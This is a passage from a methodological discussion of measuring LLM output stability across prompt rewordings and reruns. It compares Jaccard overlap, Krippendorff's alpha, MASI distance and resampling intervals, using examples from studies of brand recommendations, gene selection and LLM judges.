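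The approximation assumes that every option is equally likely. But a few well-known products may appear in almost any answer about software, which raises the overlap even between answers to quite different requests. An open-ended request for recommendations also has no fixed candidate pool, so *n* has no obvious value. A study in which the model selects from a supplied list should report the list's length, since readers need it to work out the chance level.

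### Empty lists

Sometimes no option qualifies, so the right answer is an empty list. When two lists are both empty, their intersection and union are empty too, so J is 0/0 and the researcher needs a rule for such pairs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues score them as 1, full agreement, while Schulte and colleagues leave them out.

The rule for scoring two empty lists can change the average a great deal. Suppose a model returns two empty lists for each of four items out of ten, and J averages 0.50 on the other six. The overall average is 0.70 if empty pairs score 1, 0.50 if the researcher leaves them out, and 0.30 if they score 0. Scoring them as 1 is reasonable if an empty list is a real answer, such as "no gene meets the threshold". If the lists are empty because the model refused or the software failed to read the answer, a score of 1 counts a failure as perfect agreement. It is safest to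 report the number of empty pairs and the average without them.

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had three models select genes from a table. One prompt asked for every gene that met a strict statistical threshold, but no gene met it. ChatGPT and Gemini both scored a J of 1.00 against the correct answer, which is possible only if the J of two empty lists is counted as 1. Claude scored 0, so it must have named at least one gene. The overlap coefficient is undefined for all three models because the correct list has a length of 0, although the paper reports it as 0 for Claude.

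### Matching names

Jaccard overlap depends on whether "HubSpot" and "HubSpot CRM" count as the same element. If two lists contain the same five products but write one name differently, exact text matching finds four shared elements and six distinct ones, so J is 0.67 when it should be 1.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compared keywords from English and Norwegian answers to the same questions. J averaged 0.017 for the keywords as written and 0.530 when they were matched by meaning. The first figure is low mostly because the answers were in different languages. The second depends on how similar two keywords have to be to count as a match, so it is not comparable with a J based on exact names.

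Standardising the names can also introduce errors. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to extract the elements from each answer and merge different names for the same thing. Reruns look less alike than they are if the model fails to merge two such names, and more alike if it merges names for different things. Two annotators checked 180 of the extracted lists and found errors in about 1% of them.

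In a study of wordings, these errors may not be random. A prompt that asks for "companies" may return "Salesforce", while one that asks for "products" may return "Sales Cloud", one of Salesforce's products. Whether these answers match depends on whether the study is about companies or products, which the researcher should decide before calculating the overlap.

### Overlap between words in free text

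Some researchers apply the same formula to free text by treating each answer as a set of words. The result is much harder to interpret than an overlap between selected options, because word overlap is a poor guide to the meaning of answers, just as it is for prompts. For example, "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" contradict each other but have a J of 0.86.

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, note that word overlap ignores word order and negation. They also use a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Two unrelated answers will also usually share common words such as "the" and "is". For this reason, when Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared a model's answers by shared tokens in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, they repeated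 the comparison with pairs of neighbouring words and with content words alone. If a free-text answer contains recommendations, the researcher can extract the recommended options and compare those, though the extraction will introduce some errors.

### How much lists vary between reruns

As with labels, researchers have to compare agreement between wordings with agreement between reruns of the same prompt. For lists, this baseline varies widely between tasks. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran one prompt ten times through a system that searches the web and writes long reports. The median J was about 0.12 for the people, organisations and other entities in the reports, and just over 0.01 for the web pages they cited.

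| Study | Elements compared | J between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Elements of list answers | 0.60 on average |
| Schulte and colleagues | Brands in search answers | 0.33–0.48, depending on the market |
| Schulte and colleagues | Websites cited in search answers | 0.32–0.43, depending on the market |
| *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* | Entities in long reports | 0.12 (median) |
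| *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* | Web pages cited in long reports | 0.01 (median) |

A J of 0.30 between two wordings would be far below the first of these baselines but above the last two.

Paraphrases can serve as a baseline for larger changes to a prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) tests whether a cue about a user's identity changes the recommendations. It also generates recommendations under three paraphrases to separate the cue's effect from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

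### Product recommendations

In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of rerunning a prompt and rewording it. The researchers, who work at the firm Unusual, wanted to test a common way of tracking how often AI assistants recommend a brand, which is to send a small, fixed set of prompts at regular intervals and count the mentions. If the recommendations depend heavily on the exact prompt, the count is a poor predictor of what other buyers will see.

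The researchers wrote about five variants of each of about 20 requests for business software, professional services or consumer products. They sent each variant 20 times to each of three setups: GPT-5.4 mini at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort. Both models could search the web. For the baseline, they sent 50 prompts 30 times each on a single day, without rewording them, and added Sonnet at high effort. Each part of the study had about 6,000 runs.

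Two other language models labelled the brands in every answer, and a brand counted as recommended only if both models labelled it that way. A program then converted the names to lowercase and removed punctuation before comparing them.

| Comparison | J | Share of each list in common, if the lists are equally long |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, repeated | 0.50–0.61 | 67–76% |
| Same prompt, other company's model | 0.33 | 50% |
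| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 45% |
| Added constraint | 0.135 | 24% |

A cosmetic rewording replaces a word with a synonym or changes the form of the sentence, such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (CRM is customer relationship management software). The 95% interval for overlap under these rewordings is 0.215 to 0.361, well below the lowest overlap between reruns, 0.50. Higher reasoning effort changed the overlap between wordings by no more than 0.05.

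Jack and colleagues also say that rewording the prompt changes the recommendations more than switching to the other company's model. The interval is too wide to establish this because it includes both 0.33 and the value of about 0.35 that a companion paper, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), found between the two companies' models in four batches of prompts. The two effects appear to be about the same size, which is still large for a change as small as "best" to "top".

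The variants with an added constraint change the question rather than paraphrase it. For example, one changes "CRM" to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people", and another changes the best CRM in the UK to the best in Germany. A good adviser would give different lists for these prompts, because a program that suits a large bank may be a poor choice for a startup, and some products are not sold in every country. The J of 0.135 shows that a brand's position under a general prompt is a poor guide to its position under a specific one, but it is not evidence that the models are inconsistent.

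Some of the cosmetic rewordings may also change the request. The examples include "recommend a CRM", a request for one product, and "compare top CRMs", a request for several. If a model recommends one product in reply to the first and five in reply to the second, J cannot exceed 0.20. The paper does not report list lengths, an overlap coefficient or separate results for synonyms, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from such rewordings.

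The baseline is also weak because it comes from different prompts. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were, while topic, service and country together accounted for less than 5%. If the 20 reworded requests produced less stable lists than the 50 baseline prompts, some of the drop from about 0.55 to 0.288 would have occurred without any rewording. Jack and colleagues sent each variant 20 times, so they could have calculated the overlap between reruns of the same prompts.

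Extraction errors are a less likely explanation for the drop, because reruns and rewordings went through the same extraction procedure, so errors should have lowered both figures. Extraction probably does account for some of the variation between reruns, since the lists that the two extracting models produced from the same answer had a J of only 0.65 to 0.67.

### Small edits to search queries

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of rewording a web search query depends heavily on the system. They reworded 200 queries in ways that clearly preserved the request: switching between "what is" and "what's", abbreviating or spelling out a word, or adding or removing a question mark. They then compared the ranked lists of sources using rank-biased overlap with a persistence of 0.9.

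| System | Same query, repeated | Original and edited query |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above the search results) | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary Google search | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The edits had a large effect on AI Overviews and almost none on Gemini. But Gemini's sources already varied a lot between reruns, which can hide an effect of wording. After an edit, the two systems' lists were about equally unstable. The repeated queries came from a sample of 100, so the two columns may cover different queries, as in the study by Jack and colleagues.

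Ordinary search results also changed, even though a language model doesn't write them. This supports an explanation that Jack and colleagues offer for their own results, which is that a small change to the prompt leads the search tool to retrieve different pages, and the model then recommends the brands it finds there. If they are right, part of the disagreement comes from the search tool and not from how the model interprets the request.

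### Gene selection

Riasat gave the models a fixed table and no search tool, so retrieval could not affect the results. The table came from an analysis of lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, it listed an effect size, which measures how much the gene's activity differs between the two tissues, and an adjusted *p*-value, which is lower when the statistical evidence for a difference is stronger.

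GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to select the 20 genes most likely to show true differences from a list of 127 borderline genes. Each model ran ten times per prompt at temperature 0. In one wording, the instruction was to use both effect size and statistical evidence. In the other, it was to rank the genes primarily by effect size and use the *p*-value only to break ties or near-ties.

| Model | J between the two wordings | Genes in common, out of 20 |
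|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |

Two random selections of 20 genes from 127 would share about three and have a J of about 0.085. Gemini's two lists were therefore no more alike than random selections. Random variation between runs does not explain the low overlap, because each model selected the same 20 genes every time under a third prompt almost identical to the first wording.

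Riasat describes the two wordings as semantically equivalent but acknowledges that they differ in emphasis and may shift the criteria. A gene with a large effect and relatively weak evidence belongs near the top of the list under the second wording, but not necessarily under the first. This difference is large enough that a program following both instructions exactly could well produce two different lists, so a J of 1 is not the right target.

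Gemini may simply have followed the instructions. Under the prompt almost identical to the first wording, it chose exactly the 20 genes with the lowest *p*-values. If it then ranked the genes by effect size, as the second wording requires, most of the list could properly change. GPT-5.2 chose only five of those 20 genes under the same prompt. It may already have given more weight to effect size, in which case the second wording would have changed its list less. Riasat could test this by comparing each model's second list with the 20 genes that have the largest effects.

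Claude's perfect score is not evidence that it selected the genes well. Riasat separately checked ranked lists for genes that were not in the table, and found 20 such identifiers per run from Claude and none from the other two models. That check used a different prompt, so it does not establish that the lists behind the score of 1.00 also contained invented genes. But J would be 1.00 even if they did, because it compares the two lists only with each other. When a model has to choose from a supplied list, the researcher can catch this error by counting the selections under each wording that are not on that list.

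## Can alpha and Jaccard overlap be compared or combined?

An alpha of 0.5 means that answers disagree half as often as chance predicts, whereas a Jaccard overlap (J) of 0.5 means that two lists share half of their distinct options, which may be no better than chance. For example, two lists of 30 that share 20 options have a J of 20/40, or 0.5. If the model chose from 45 options, two random lists of 30 would also share 20 on average.

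A researcher therefore has to correct agreement on lists for chance before comparing it with agreement on labels. Alpha can make this correction if the researcher either splits each list into yes/no answers or keeps it whole and defines a distance between lists.

### Turning a list into yes/no answers

Selecting options from a candidate pool amounts to answering yes or no to each one. Take again the model that recommends P, Q, R, S and T under wording A, and P, Q, R, U and V under wording B:

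| | P | Q | R | S | T | U | V | Every other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Wording B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The options now take the place of items, and the researcher can calculate nominal alpha as usual. With a pool of 20 options there are 40 answers, 10 yes and 30 no, and the wordings disagree on four options:

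Dₒ = 4/20 = 0.20

Dₑ = (2 × 10 × 30)/(40 × 39) = 0.385

α = 1 − 0.20/0.385 = 0.48

Raw agreement is 80%, but 13 of the 16 matches are options that neither list includes. Artstein gives a more extreme case in a handbook chapter on annotation. In a text of 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 belong to passages about renaming genes. Two annotators who each marked 200, with none in common, would still agree on 98% of the text. Their J would be 0 and their alpha about −0.01, so both measures would detect the disagreement despite the high raw agreement.

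### How the pool changes alpha

The two lists always have a J of 3/7, or 0.43, but their alpha depends on how many options the researcher counts as available:

| Options in the pool | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.571 | 0.440 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.385 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.59 |

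As the pool grows, alpha approaches 0.60, the *Dice coefficient* of the two lists. This coefficient is twice the number of shared options divided by the combined length of the lists, here 6/10. It is also the chance that an option selected under one wording is selected under the other.

With a pool of seven options, alpha is as low as it can be, because two lists of five must share at least three. This problem occurs whenever the pool contains only options named in at least one list, because no option gets a no under both wordings and the lists can agree only on a yes. If the lists share *r* options and differ on *u*, alpha is (1 − *u*)/(2*r* + *u*). It is never above 0 when the lists differ, and it is undefined when they are identical.

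This is why Jack and colleagues reported no alpha or kappa for the two models that extracted brands from each answer. They had no fixed list of candidate brands, so a brand entered the comparison only if at least one model had named it. The Jaccard overlap between the two extracted lists was about 0.66, which means that on average roughly 80% of the brands in one list were also in the other. Alpha on the same brands would be about −0.2, and it would add almost no information because, when every brand was named by at least one model, alpha depends almost entirely on the Dice coefficient.

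### Justifying the pool

The pool is easiest to justify when the prompt supplies it, for example as a fixed list of topics. Even then, the model may not have considered every option. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) illustrates this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal they see, but all agree that there is no horse, so adding irrelevant animals to the list raises raw agreement without making anyone more reliable. On an aircraft inspection checklist, by contrast, most boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who both leave a box empty have each confirmed that a defect is absent.

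Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to state whether they fixed the list of options in advance and whether they expected every annotator to consider all of it. They also warn against removing unused options afterwards because of their effect on the score.

An open-ended request for recommendations has no obvious pool of options. Researchers who treat the pool as very large can report the Dice coefficient, because any pool above 50 options gives these two lists an alpha within 0.04 of it. If only a dozen programs are serious contenders, a pool of 12 is more realistic, and alpha is 0.34. When researchers cannot justify one pool, they can report alpha for a small and a large one.

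### Estimating chance for each option

The calculation so far uses one overall share of yes answers for every option. If the model selects from the same options for many items, the researcher can instead estimate chance agreement separately for each option, based on how often the model selects it across all items.

An option that the model never selects then has no effect on the result, because its observed and expected disagreement are both 0. Menzner and Leidner show this with four news sentences that three people labelled using a list of 31 types of bias, 20 of which they never used. Removing those 20 lowers raw agreement from 0.91 to 0.76 and Gwet's AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65, but the coefficient with separate estimates of chance stays at 0.23.

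This method also accounts for options that the model selects almost every time. Suppose a model tags each of many articles with three topics from a list of 20. It always selects "politics" and "economy" and picks the third topic at random. Its lists under two wordings therefore share at least two topics, and J averages 0.53. Alpha with one overall share of yes answers is 0.63, which suggests fairly good agreement. With a separate estimate for each topic, alpha is 0, because the two popular topics never vary and the third matches only as often as chance predicts.

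The overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the individual options. An option that the model selects for a share *p* of items has a weight of 2*p*(1 − *p*), so rare and nearly universal options have little effect on the average. If a rare option matters, such as a label for threats of violence, the study should report agreement on it separately. In the bias example, the coefficients for individual types ranged from −0.13 to 1.00.

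### Keeping each list as one answer

A researcher can also compute alpha on lists by treating each whole list as a single answer, like a rating. This requires a distance between two lists. The simplest is Jaccard distance, 1 − J, which is 0.57 for the two lists of five.

Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a distance that also depends on how the sets are related. MASI distance is

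1 − J × M

where M is:

- 1 if the sets are identical;
- 2/3 if one set contains all of the other and more;
- 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has something the other lacks;
- 0 if they share nothing.

The two lists of five overlap without either containing the other, so their MASI distance is 1 − 3/7 × 1/3 = 0.86.

The factor M makes replacing an option increase the distance more than adding one. If one wording produces P, Q and R and another adds S and T, J is 0.60 and the MASI distance is 0.60. If the wordings produce P, Q, R, S and P, Q, R, T, J is again 0.60 but the distance is 0.80. This is reasonable for labelling text, where a shorter list may come from a more cautious reading and a replaced label suggests a different reading. It is harder to justify when the prompt fixes the length of the list. Two different lists of equal length can never be nested, so M cuts the overlap to a third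 for every pair that doesn't match exactly.

NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language, calculates MASI distance with this formula. Another formula with the same name multiplies Jaccard distance by 1/3 for nested sets and 2/3 for overlapping ones, which would give the two lists a distance of 0.38 instead of 0.86. A study should therefore give the formula it used and explain how it treated two empty lists.

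### Where the expected disagreement comes from

When alpha is computed on whole lists, the expected disagreement is the average distance between two lists drawn at random from the answers to all items. Alpha therefore measures whether lists for the same item are closer together than lists for different items, and the researcher does not have to specify a pool.

Suppose the model answers many requests, and its two lists for each request always share three of five options. Alpha then depends on how much the lists for different requests have in common:

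| Options shared by lists for different requests | Alpha with Jaccard distance | Alpha with MASI distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, rewording a request changes the list as much as making a different request does, so the lists give no evidence that the model responds to what is being asked.

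The method fails in the first row. If one request is for accounting software and another is for running shoes, their lists have nothing in common, so the expected disagreement is 1 and alpha with Jaccard distance equals the average J, 0.43. The correction for chance has no effect here, although the result looks corrected. It would have had no effect even if the model had picked five accounting programs at random from a list of eight. When each item has its own options, the researcher has to estimate the overlap expected by chance from each item's own pool.

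The method also fails for a single item. Observed and expected disagreement are then calculated from the same lists, so they are equal, and alpha is 0 whenever any of the lists differ.

### MASI distance in a study of eight models

Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, used alpha with MASI distance in a setting that suits it. They studied 668 workplace interviews, divided into 13,166 short passages on six themes. Eight models each wrote a codebook (a list of labels with definitions) for every theme. Each model then labelled all the passages three times with its own codebook and three times with one written by Claude Opus 4.8. A passage could receive several labels or none, and all the passages on a theme had the same labels available.

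Across three runs with its own codebook, a model's alpha averaged between 0.76 (DeepSeek v4-pro) and 0.92 (Claude Fable 5). When all eight models used the shared codebook, alpha was 0.66 to 0.72 between models, depending on the theme, and 0.78 to 0.91 across a model's own runs. These two shared-codebook ranges can be compared fairly because they involve the same passages, labels and distance. The results for the models' own codebooks are harder to compare with one another, because GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 15 labels per theme and DeepSeek 25, and a different set of labels changes both the observed and the expected disagreement.

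The researchers count two empty sets as full agreement, which can raise alpha considerably. With their own codebooks, the models left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages unlabelled, including some they had skipped by mistake. Suppose 40% of passages get no label in either run, and for the rest the average distance is 0.30 within a passage and 0.95 between passages. Alpha is then 0.68 for the labelled passages and 0.78 for all passages. Both figures are useful, since deciding that no label applies is part of the task, but only the first measures how consistently the model chooses among labels.

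### Measures from feature selection

Statisticians faced the same problem in *feature selection*, where an algorithm chooses which columns of a data set to use for prediction. They run the algorithm on several samples of the data and check whether it chooses the same columns each time. The samples correspond to the wordings, and the columns correspond to the candidate pool.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects the number of shared options for chance. If two lists of *k* options from a pool of *n* share *r*, the index is

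(*r* − *k*²/*n*) / (*k* − *k*²/*n*) = (*rn* − *k*²) / (*k*(*n* − *k*))

Here *k*²/*n* is the average number of options that two random lists would share. The index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. For the two lists of five, the index is −0.40 with a pool of seven options, 0.47 with 20 and 0.59 with 200.

These values are close to the alphas for the same pools because the two calculations are nearly the same. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) proved that their measure always equals Fleiss's kappa on the yes/no table, and also equals Kuncheva's index when all the lists have the same length. Alpha differs from this kappa only by its small-sample correction, which is why alpha is −0.30 instead of −0.40 for the smallest pool.

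Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length. The measure by Nogueira and colleagues allows any lengths but treats a difference in length as disagreement. For example, if one wording produces five options from a pool of 100 and another produces the same five plus 15 more, their measure gives 0.31.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared 15 earlier measures against five properties they consider essential, and none had all five. Jaccard overlap lacked only the correction for chance.

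Riasat's gene lists show how the choice of pool affects the correction. With the 127 genes in the prompt as the pool, Kuncheva's index is −0.01 for Gemini's two lists and 0.82 for GPT-5.2's. If the pool were instead all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes, Gemini's index would be 0.15, and its lists would seem to agree more than expected by chance. The smaller pool is the right one here because the model could choose only from those 127 genes.

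These measures assume that a random selector is equally likely to pick any option, so they would give a high score to the model that always selects "politics" and "economy". Feature selection also has the advantage that the number of columns is always known, which is not true of the options in many language-model tasks.

### Choosing a measure

| Output | Main measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
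| One label per item | Nominal alpha | Raw agreement and the share of each label |
| One rating per item | Ordinal or interval alpha | The average shift between wordings |
| Several labels per item, with the same options for every item | Alpha with chance estimated for each option, or with Jaccard or MASI distance | Agreement on each label and the share of empty answers |
| A selection from a supplied list | Jaccard overlap and a chance-corrected index | The size of the pool and the length of the lists |
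| An open-ended list | Jaccard overlap across wordings and across reruns | The length of the lists and the rules for matching names |
| A ranked list | Rank-biased overlap | Jaccard overlap and the persistence setting |

When an item can have several labels and leaving one out is a meaningful decision, as on the inspection checklist, yes/no answers for each option are the better choice. If only the selected labels matter, Jaccard or MASI distance is better, because options that neither list includes do not affect it.

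Some studies need both alpha and Jaccard overlap, for example when a model labels complaints and also lists the products involved. Averaging the two gives a number with no clear meaning. A model with an alpha of 0.80 and a J of 0.30 has the same average, 0.55, as a model with an alpha of 0.40 and a J of 0.70, although the first is much more consistent at labelling and the second at listing. Even when both measures are calculated from the same answers, the average can change with the size of the pool. For the two lists of five, it is 0.06 with a pool of seven and 0.51 with a pool of 200.

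It is better to report each measure beside its value for reruns of the same prompt. Even then, if rewording lowers alpha by 0.10 and Jaccard overlap by 0.30, the lists are not necessarily three times as sensitive as the labels, because the two scales have different units. The study can make the practical effect clearer by also reporting how many labels changed per 100 complaints and how many products were replaced per list.

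## How far can a result from few items or few wordings be trusted?

When a study has only ten items, one answer can change alpha a lot. Alpha for the ten-statement table is 0.61. If the model had answered yes to statement 5 under one of the wordings, a fourth statement would be split and alpha would fall to 0.46. If it had answered no to statement 10 under wording A, that statement would be a unanimous no and alpha would rise to 0.74.

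The effect can be larger when one answer is rare. In the skewed version of the table, with 26 yeses and 4 noes, the same change to statement 10 raises alpha from 0.16 to 0.54. With 100 statements in the original proportions, one changed answer moves alpha by only about 0.014.

A single item can also noticeably change alpha. In Krippendorff's example with twelve items, the four observers put one item in four different categories. Hughes (2022) found in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* that removing this item raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.857.

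### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval estimates how much alpha might have varied if the study had used other items of the same kind. For the ten-statement table, the steps are:

1. Write each statement on a card, together with its three answers.
2. Draw a card at random, record it and put it back. Repeat this until there are ten draws. Some statements will appear more than once and others not at all.
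3. Calculate alpha for the ten draws, including a new expected disagreement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Sort the alphas and remove the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

This is called a percentile bootstrap. It gives an interval of about 0.09 to 1.00 for the ten statements, so the table says very little about the model's alpha on other statements. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. If the proportions stay the same, the approximate intervals are:

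| Statements | 95% interval for alpha |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 to 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.42 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 to 0.63 |

### Why whole items have to be resampled

Alpha compares answers to the same item, so resampling has to keep all the answers to an item together. Barrie and colleagues describe the resampling for the Prompt Stability Score in two different ways. Their main text describes resampling items for the comparison across prompts, but their appendix describes resampling annotation records, each of which is one answer to one item under one wording.

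The appendix says that it documents the code as implemented, so it is probably the better guide to the published intervals. According to promptstability's *API Reference*, the function that calculates them takes a table of annotations, the column that identifies the rater, the number of resamples and the confidence level, with no setting for resampling items instead.

Resampling records drops some answers from an item and repeats others. If the software counts a repeated record as two answers, the two copies form a pair that always matches. With three wordings, a third of the pairs within an item would be of this kind, and the average alpha across resamples of the ten-statement table would be about 0.73 instead of 0.61. With ten wordings the bias is smaller and would raise an alpha of 0.60 to about 0.64. The bias affects the estimate as well as the interval, because Barrie and colleagues'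 routine reports the average of the resampled alphas as its estimate. If the software merges the copies, this bias disappears, and each resample is the original table with more than a third of its answers missing.

Either way, the interval is likely to be too narrow. Suppose a model judges 100 items under ten wordings. It is unanimous on 90 of them, half yes and half no, and splits five to five on the other ten. Alpha is 0.89, and the approximate intervals are:

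| What the researcher resamples | 95% interval for alpha |
|---|---|
| Whole items | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Single records, with repeated records merged | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Single records, with repeated records counted twice | 0.88 to 0.92 |

When the researcher resamples items, the number of split items usually varies between 5 and 16. This number hardly changes when the researcher resamples records, because nearly all the items remain in every resample. The narrower intervals from resampling records describe what would happen if the study had lost some of its answers, but a reader usually wants to know what would happen with other items.

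Users of the package can avoid the problem with a few lines of their own code, because it returns the individual annotations along with the scores, as the usage example in PyPI's *promptstability* shows. Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items, keeping together all of an item's answers, including repeats, under both wordings. Their code has no default resampling unit, so users must name one.

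### Intervals from ten or twenty items

Even with the right unit, a percentile bootstrap is unreliable when there are few items. The interval for the ten statements extends to 1.00 because about 2.8% of the resamples contain none of the three split statements. But alpha cannot be exactly 1 for any population that includes those three statements, because the model's judgments of them differed across wordings.

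The problem is worse when all ten statements are unanimous. Alpha is then 1 in every resample that contains both yes and no items, so the interval has zero width. Yet a model that splits on a quarter of all statements would still have about a 6% chance of being unanimous on ten.

Hughes tested intervals for alpha by simulating studies in which the true value was known. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of such studies. Each simulated study had 64 scores, from 16 items with 4 raters, 8 items with 8 raters, or 4 items with 16 raters. The usual bootstrap, which recalculates the observed disagreement for each resample but keeps the expected disagreement fixed, worked well when alpha was low. As alpha rose, its intervals contained the true value far too rarely. Recalculating both disagreements, as in step 3 above, helped considerably, but the intervals still contained the true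 value too rarely. Hughes explains that resamples of a few items contain so many duplicates that they vary less than the original data.

The estimates were also too low on average, by up to nearly 10% with 16 items, about 15% with 8 and about 30% with 4. For the same number of answers, using more items and fewer wordings is therefore better, at least for estimating alpha across the wordings used.

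Hughes recommends a *jackknife*, which leaves out each item in turn and uses the variation in the results to calculate an interval. In the simulations, its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Hughes combines it with a slightly different estimate of alpha. For Krippendorff's twelve items, the two methods give:

| Method | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Customary bootstrap | 0.743 | 0.459 to 1.000 |
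| Jackknife | 0.756 | 0.228 to 0.951 |

The simulations of coverage used continuous scores. For categories, the true value of alpha is not precisely defined, so Hughes could compare only the averages and variances of the two estimates. These followed much the same pattern as for continuous scores, but that is weaker evidence that the jackknife works for yes/no answers. Hughes also notes that even the customary bootstrap works well with large data sets.

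A small study can also report a simpler figure, the share of items on which all wordings give the same judgment, with a Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that has a nonzero width even when the share is 0% or 100%. If the judgments match on seven items out of ten, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. If they match on all ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. Jack and colleagues use Wilson intervals for how often a brand appears in repeated answers to one prompt. When the true rate is near 50%, the margin is about 20 percentage points with 20 runs and 17 with 30.

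Another precaution is to set a minimum sample size. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not report the difference between paraphrase and rerun agreement for a judge with fewer than 100 usable items on a task. This rule excluded two judges on the preference task, one with 17 items and the other with 80.

### Items that share a source

Resampling items assumes that they are independent of one another, but many data sets contain several items from the same source. All four tasks in JudgeSense do:

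| Task | Items | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 250 | 50 search topics |
| Coherence | 250 | 92 documents |
| Factuality | 250 | 125 question records |
| Preference | 130 | 68 questions |

If one wording is confusing for searches on a particular topic, a judge may change its answers on all five items from that topic. If all the items on a topic behaved identically, the 250 relevance items would provide only as much information as 50 independent items. If the correlation between items on the same topic were 0.2, they would provide as much information as about 140 independent items, because the effective number is 250/(1 + 4 × 0.2).

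A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole sources. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did so, none of their intervals for the average over judges widened by more than 0.002, so rewording seems to have affected items from the same source almost independently. These intervals treat the tested judges as fixed, so they do not cover uncertainty about other judges. Intervals could also widen more on other data sets, such as one with 20 sentences from each of ten articles.

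The right unit can be easy to miss. An earlier version of this analysis identified sources from the items' names, although the data set recorded the real sources in a separate field. It treated every factuality and preference item as having its own source, so the supposedly source-based intervals for those two tasks were the same as the ordinary item-based ones.

### Effects too small to detect

A small study may find no clear effect of wording because there is none or because the study could not have detected it. The *minimum detectable effect* helps tell these cases apart. It is the smallest true effect that a study of that size would have an 80% chance of distinguishing from zero, or about 2.8 standard errors.

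Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the minimum detectable effect for the 87 judge-task results with high enough rerun agreement. In 36 of them, the estimated effect of rewording was smaller than that minimum.

| Task | Results | Smaller than the minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0 |
| Factuality | 24 | 10 |
| Preference | 20 | 13 |
| Relevance | 24 | 13 |

Rewording lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement on preference by 0.019, with an interval from 0 to 0.046. The interval's width implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033. Detecting an effect of 0.02, the researchers' threshold for practical importance, would take about 350 such items instead of 130.

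The researchers go too far in calling all 36 of these results uninformative. In their exploratory test, 68 of the 87 results differed significantly from zero, so at least 17 of the 36 must have. One of these is Claude Opus 4.7's result on factuality, a drop of 0.030 with an interval from 0.006 to 0.056. The minimum detectable effect is most useful for planning a study, but once the data are in, the interval is a better guide to which effects are still plausible.

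### Pairs of lists are not independent

The number of Jaccard overlap (J) comparisons can make a study look much larger than it is. Thirty runs of a prompt produce 30 lists but 435 pairs, and each list is in 29 of those pairs, so one unusual list lowers 29 values of J.

Pairs from the same request also resemble one another, because some requests have a few obvious answers and others have many. Suppose a study has 20 requests with 1,000 pairs of lists each, and the average J varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the overall average is then about 0.2/√20, or 0.045. If J has a standard deviation of 0.25 across all 20,000 pairs, treating them as independent would give a standard error of only 0.002. More runs per request would reduce the 0.002 figure but barely change the 0.045.

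Jack and colleagues avoid this by resampling groups of related prompts. For cosmetic rewordings, where J averaged 0.288, this gives the interval of 0.215 to 0.361. The thousands of runs come from only about 20 base requests, so there can be no more than about 20 groups. If there were exactly 20, the interval's width implies that average overlap had a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 across groups. With so few groups to resample, the bootstrap interval may still be somewhat too narrow.

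Resampling the lists within a request would raise the average overlap, because a list drawn twice has an overlap of 1 with its copy. Resampling single annotation records introduces the same error.

### More items do not make up for few wordings

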